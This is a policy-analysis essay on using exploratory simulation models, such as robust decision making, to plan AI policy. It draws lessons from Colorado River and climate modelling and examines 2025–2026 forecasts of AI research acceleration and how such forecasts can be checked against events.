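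Workman and colleagues' criticism of integrated assessment models is plausible and draws on a substantial literature, but the evidence that the models changed policy is weaker. They accept that the models don't usually feed directly into national policy, and that researchers understand little about how detailed modelling affects final decisions. Governments may also have liked carbon removal because it let them postpone unpopular measures, in which case a different kind of model would have made less difference.

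The article proposes RDM as a remedy and describes how a study could work, but doesn't carry one out. It suggests simulating the portfolios with an existing integrated assessment model, or a faster imitation of one. Any structural error in that model would then be present in every future, however widely the analysts varied the costs.

In 2016 Molina-Perez used exploratory modelling to test seven policies for spreading clean energy technology, including carbon taxes and subsidies from an international fund, in 3,600 combinations of climate and technological assumptions. International carbon taxes could move the world away from fossil fuels, but in many of the futures they did so too slowly to meet the goals of the Paris Agreement. No single policy performed well in every future, so Molina-Perez worked out rules for switching between policies as conditions changed. These rules are more informative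 than one optimal pathway, but the study doesn't show that a government would have followed them.

### What carries over to AI

The Colorado analysts had advantages that nobody working on AI policy has, including long flow records and a model that Reclamation already used for planning. They disagreed about how much water would enter the river, but they agreed about what happens when a dam releases it. Federal officials can also decide how much to release. An AI regulator can't set the speed of a laboratory's research, and the laboratory may respond to a rule by moving abroad or hiding its work.

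AI policy also has less time. The latest Colorado process took about 38 months from its formal start to the final decision. In that time, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow about 43-fold if it doubled every 7 months, and about 1,500-fold if it doubled every 3.6 months, as it has recently. An AI study on that schedule would probably be out of date before anyone used it. A simple model is much quicker to build and run, as Sacramento's was, but it leaves more out.

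Supporters of RDM have a good reply, which is that the method was built for cases where predictive models are weak. If reliable models of AI existed, governments could use their forecasts instead. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, says that the method aims to improve decisions, not predictions. When the planning director of a large Californian water district was asked whether he trusted his climate models, he said that he didn't necessarily, but that he would have confidence in his contingency plans once the analysis was complete.

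This reply works when the doubt is about the inputs and at least one version of the model describes roughly what a policy does. The water district could be wrong about rainfall and still be right that a new reservoir stores water. For many AI policies, even the direction of the effect is in dispute. A cap on computing power might slow dangerous research, or it might only let a less careful country take the lead. An analyst can include both possibilities as rival models but may find that the policy works in one and fails in the other, which is useful to know but far from a robust plan. Lempert and colleagues recommend qualitative methods when most of the possible states of the world are unknown. How much of AI policy this describes depends partly on how well models of AI match what happens.

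The method should transfer best to decisions that resemble water planning, such as how many AI evaluators to train, how much power to set aside for data centres and how much money to keep for unemployment benefits. A government controls these decisions and can measure much of what matters to them. It may also face fewer legal obstacles than Sacramento did if no law requires it to base the decision on a single forecast. An agreement between rival countries is more like the Colorado negotiations, where careful analysis of the river did not settle how the states should share it.

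AI agencies could also collect the evidence that other fields lack. Before seeing the simulation results, officials could write down which policy they prefer and what would change their minds. Afterwards, they could record what they chose and why. If several agencies did this, including some that made similar decisions without a simulation, researchers could find out how often the analysis changes a choice. Learning whether those changes were for the better would take longer.

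## How far models of AI's future can be checked against events

Events can show that a forecast was wrong, but it is less obvious what would count against an exploratory study, which covers thousands of futures without predicting any of them. Analysts can still check parts of the model. They can compare its inputs with data, such as records of company spending on chips. They can also test a mechanism on a case whose outcome they already know. For example, they could fit a model of how firms adopt software to data up to 2015 and see whether it reproduces the next ten years. AI regulation is too new to offer many such cases. Later, analysts can check whether the study's ranges contained what happened.

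The model also has to be accurate enough for the decision. A model that could be wrong by a factor of two about the pace of AI progress may be adequate for deciding whether to train more evaluators, if that is worth doing across that range. It is too inaccurate for choosing the month licensing should begin.

### Why a match with the data proves little

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), by Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz, makes the classic argument that nobody can verify such models. A mathematician can verify a theorem because everything that bears on it is known, but groundwater is an open system. It flows through rock that geologists have sampled at only a few boreholes, and factors outside the model can affect it. If a prediction fails, the modellers can't be sure which assumption was wrong. If it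 succeeds, two errors may have cancelled out, or a different model might have fitted just as well. Agreement with observations therefore supports a model only to some degree.

Two models of AI progress can also fit the same data but predict different effects of a policy, and the data then can't show which prediction is right. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the estimated doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress to help from AI. On a logarithmic scale, that means AI multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or 1.74, and everything else multiplies it by 1.15. A rival model with the two numbers swapped would match the doubling equally well. But if a government banned the use of AI in AI research, the pace would fall to 1.15 times the rate before the doubling in the first model, and to 1.74 times that rate in the second.

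In *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (2020), Andrea Saltelli and colleagues ask modellers to test how much their assumptions matter, avoid false precision, admit ignorance and disclose the interests and values behind a model. They also warn against excessive complexity. More detail can make a result less certain. For example, if a result is the product of four quantities, each known only to within a factor of 2 and with independent errors, it is uncertain by a factor of about 4. With sixteen such quantities, it is uncertain by a factor of about 16.

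Exploratory modellers such as Bankes accept most of this and make only conditional claims, such as "if growth is this fast and safety progress this slow, light rules fail". A computer can establish that such a claim is true of the model, but a minister also needs it to be true of the world, which Oreskes and her co-authors say nobody can verify. Limiting the claims in this way therefore only partly answers the objection.

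Chen suggests judging an exploratory model by whether using it raised considerations people had not anticipated. Chen cites Joshua Epstein's list of sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model, and his example of plate tectonics, which explains earthquakes without predicting the next one. Epstein's point about prediction is fair, but geologists have plenty of other evidence for plate tectonics. A wrong model of AI development could also raise considerations people had not anticipated.

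### What a study fixed in early 2025 would have missed

CFG, a Brussels think tank, worked on a set of AI scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. It began with 25 parameters and revised the scenarios as AI developed. A simulation study with the same April 2025 cutoff would have had to choose its parameter ranges from the evidence available by then.

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI can complete at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. An analyst who relied on the long-run trend might have chosen a range of 5 to 9 months for the doubling time. AI could complete tasks of about an hour in March 2025, and 20 months later the best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

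| Range for the doubling time | Task length after 20 months | Contains 27 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 months | 5 to 16 hours | No |
| 3 to 12 months | 3 to 100 hours | Yes |

A wider range would therefore have helped here, but few policies work equally well when AI can do three hours of work and when it can do a hundred. An analyst could make the range wide enough to include whatever happens, but then every policy would fail somewhere in it and the study would be of little use.

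A measured input can go out of date even if a model includes its full confidence interval. In an experiment in early 2025, METR (2026) found that using AI made software developers take 19 percent longer over their tasks, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. An analyst who used that interval as the input range would have simulated only futures in which AI slows developers down. The interval describes how precisely METR measured the average effect at one time and doesn't show how fast that average might change.

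By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than its earlier estimates implied, but it could not measure the change well. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and some developers were running several AI agents at once, which made their time records unreliable.

### The disagreement over acceleration

Analysts can check a range against events only if they know what happened, and in late 2026 experts disagree about that. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, using results from released and unreleased models, data on staff and computing power, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. Its main estimate is that progress was twice as fast as before. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses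 the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times if METR includes models from other laboratories.

Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at publicly released AI systems could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased systems rule that out. An outsider who tests a model of AI progress against public data may therefore reject a correct model or accept a wrong one.

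Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on the model of that name, reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some parts of the work were becoming automated. By the end of November, the head of Google DeepMind was calling AI that helps build its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

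| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate for Anthropic | About 2 |
| Range across METR's benchmark analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with other laboratories' models included | 1.4 |
| Greenblatt's earlier expectation for 2026, as Mowshowitz reports it | 1.15 to 1.3 |
| Google in October, for its own research | No significant acceleration |

Google and METR could both be right, because they were studying different companies. A simulation that assumes one pace for the whole industry can't represent a leader that accelerates while its rival does not, and that difference could determine whether the leader can pause without losing its lead.

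Even a detailed scenario can pass one check and fail another. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the story's pace. They got this figure by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. They later raised the 65 percent figure to about 75 percent.

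In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that if METR is right, AI's contribution to the pace of research is five months ahead of the same story. This contribution matters more than benchmark scores for what happens next, because faster research speeds up everything else, but it is much harder to measure.

### Wrong numbers and missing mechanisms

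A study can miss an event because the true value of a parameter fell outside the range tested (parameter error) or because the model had the wrong form (structural error). Widening the ranges can fix parameter error but often not structural error. For example, one model might assume that task length always doubles every 3.6 months, METR's recent figure. Another might start at that rate but assume that AI speeds up AI research enough to double the pace of progress every year.

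| Model | Growth after 12 months | Growth after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| Pace of progress doubles every year | 28-fold | 22,000-fold |

An analyst could try to imitate the second model by changing the doubling time in the first. A constant doubling time of 2.5 months matches the first year but gives only about 800-fold growth after two. Shortening it to 1.7 months matches the second year, but then growth after one year is nearly 150-fold. No single value matches both, so even thousands of runs with different doubling times would never produce this future. The runs also couldn't show what a rule against using AI in AI research would achieve, because the first model contains nothing that the rule would affect.

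The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how much the form of a model can matter. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* criticises the models behind the AI 2027 scenario, especially their assumption that the length of tasks AI can complete would grow faster than exponentially, which has little empirical support. The forecasters agreed that more validation would be welcome but thought it not feasible without leaving out important factors.

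The forecasters' median date for the full automation of coding moved three to five years later when they replaced their models in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes this shift mainly to improvements in how they modelled the automation of AI research, and less to new evidence.

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew what task length would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite length would. They added two other ways of estimating the date, from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up their software engineers, and said they felt somewhat more confident.

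Less than three months later, METR's report surprised them. They calculated from it that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a figure that high by November. All of them now expect that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Before the report, Kokotajlo had expected it soonest, and even he had given only a 50 percent chance of it arriving before 2029.

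Their model already let AI speed up AI research, so the mechanism wasn't simply missing. If the chance was just under 4 percent, 10,000 runs would include nearly 400 with an acceleration of at least 1.7. An exploratory analyst would have tested policies in those runs, which someone reading only the median date would have missed. Keeping the whole ensemble has that advantage, but it doesn't show which of the many futures with a 4 percent chance a government should spend money preparing for.

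Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping the model's structure and parameter distributions but discarding every run that did not have an acceleration of about 1.7 in November 2026. In the remaining runs, the median date for AI that can replace the best researchers is February 2027. When they also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because the typical run that reached 1.7 by November had been accelerating faster than that.

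Filtering is a sensible way to learn from events, but it can only select from runs the model can already produce. If research accelerated for a reason the model leaves out, some runs will still match by accident, and their predictions for 2027 may be badly wrong. Lifland and colleagues considered whether different parameters or changes to the model could explain their error, but reached no firm conclusion. The August model's error may also be smaller than it now seems, because the true acceleration could be near the bottom of METR's range.

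### Rival models and the search for surprises

Several models are better than one if they fail for different reasons. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used several to interpret Anthropic's figures on code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If each line of code was as useful as before, every model implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output.

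That condition matters a great deal. If output rises with the square root of the amount of useful code, eight times as much code means 2.8 times the output. If each line is half as useful, output is only 2.0 times as high, and if each is a quarter as useful, 1.4 times. The models all share the same assumption about how useful the code is, so their agreement can't show whether it is right. Kwa states the assumption and notes that others at METR disagree with the modelling.

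The November forecasts have a similar weakness. Lifland and colleagues used several methods, most of which have AI that can replace the best researchers arriving between February 2027 and mid-2028. But most of these methods extrapolate from recent progress, and several rely on Anthropic's data or on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, which Lifland and colleagues think may be too high. If progress in 2026 turns out to have been unusually fast, most of the methods will be wrong in the same direction.

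Analysts can also look for surprises deliberately, by asking critics to invent a mechanism that would make a favoured policy fail and then building it into the model. This helps because modellers tend to assume the future will resemble the present. Workman and colleagues point out that the energy technologies in climate models running to 2100 look very similar to today's. An AI modeller in early 2025 could have asked what would happen if AI began to speed up research at one company but not at its rivals.

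Nobody can know when such a search is complete, but a method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have missed can give a rough idea. Suppose two teams work separately, one listing 20 possible surprises and the other 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's surprises, so it probably found about half of all possible surprises, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams have listed 25 different surprises, so about 5 are still missing. The estimate will be too low if both teams have the same background and overlook the same things. Even a complete list would not show how large each effect could be.

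### Harm from the way people use models

People may trust an assumption more than they should when it is expressed as a number. Workman and colleagues describe this danger in climate policy, where officials may mistake a precise output for a fact about the world. They note that modellers have to choose many parameters by judgement and rarely tell outsiders which ones. If anyone analyses the uncertainty, it is often policymakers, after the modelling is finished.

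A sponsor can also get a preferred result by choosing the ranges that analysts sample from. Suppose a policy fails whenever the length of tasks AI can complete doubles in less than 4 months. If analysts sample doubling times evenly from 3 to 12 months, the policy fails in 11 percent of futures. A range of 2 to 6 months raises this to 50 percent, and a range of 5 to 12 months lowers it to zero. In early 2025 a company could have defended the last range without falsifying anything, by citing the historical trend.

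AI companies also have influence because they own much of the data. Anthropic said it redacted details from METR's report because they could speed up other developers, which is plausible. Still, a regulator who relies on such data will be setting a company's rules using evidence that the company selected.

If many organisations use one model, they may all be unprepared for the same event. Suppose five think tanks each have a 20 percent chance of overlooking an important danger. If they work independently, the chance that all five overlook it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent. If they all rely on one model that has a 20 percent chance of omitting the danger, the chance is 20 percent. Adapting a shared model to their own needs only partly reduces this risk. If the shared part has a 10 percent chance of omitting the danger and their additions don't restore it, the chance that all five overlook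 it is at least 10 percent.

Relying on the same data can have a similar effect. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the most important reason for their new forecasts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the same report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the study and had not seen the redacted evidence. Responding to the best available evidence is reasonable, but a policymaker should not count these responses as separate confirmations of METR's finding.

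### Open code and participation

Publishing a model lets critics find mistakes that its builders missed. For example, an updated version of the *AI 2027* model dealt with some of the objections in a published critique, though the critic thought that most of them still stood. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had checked the critique for errors before it appeared. Open code makes a faulty equation easy to find, but readers still have to think of any missing mechanism themselves, and few people have time to examine a complicated model.

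Analysts who can't publish everything can still show what is missing. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on what was removed. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that METR's conclusion rests partly on evidence they can't check.

Workman and colleagues want the people affected by a policy to help define the goals, options and uncertainties before anyone runs a model. They think this would make it harder to pick convenient results or avoid awkward ones. In the sponsor example, a trade union or a rival company could insist on adding doubling times below 4 months, and the report could give the failure rate under each party's range. The people affected may also know of ways the policy could fail that programmers don't. This process takes more time and money.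 Organisations with large staffs can also attend more meetings than others, so the organisers would probably have to pay some participants.

Analysts can also make their work easier to test by stating in advance what would show that it is out of date. Someone who samples doubling times from 3 to 12 months could promise to redo the study if the measured figure leaves that range. The latest estimate, 3.6 months, is already close to the lower end. This check depends on being able to measure the doubling time, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.
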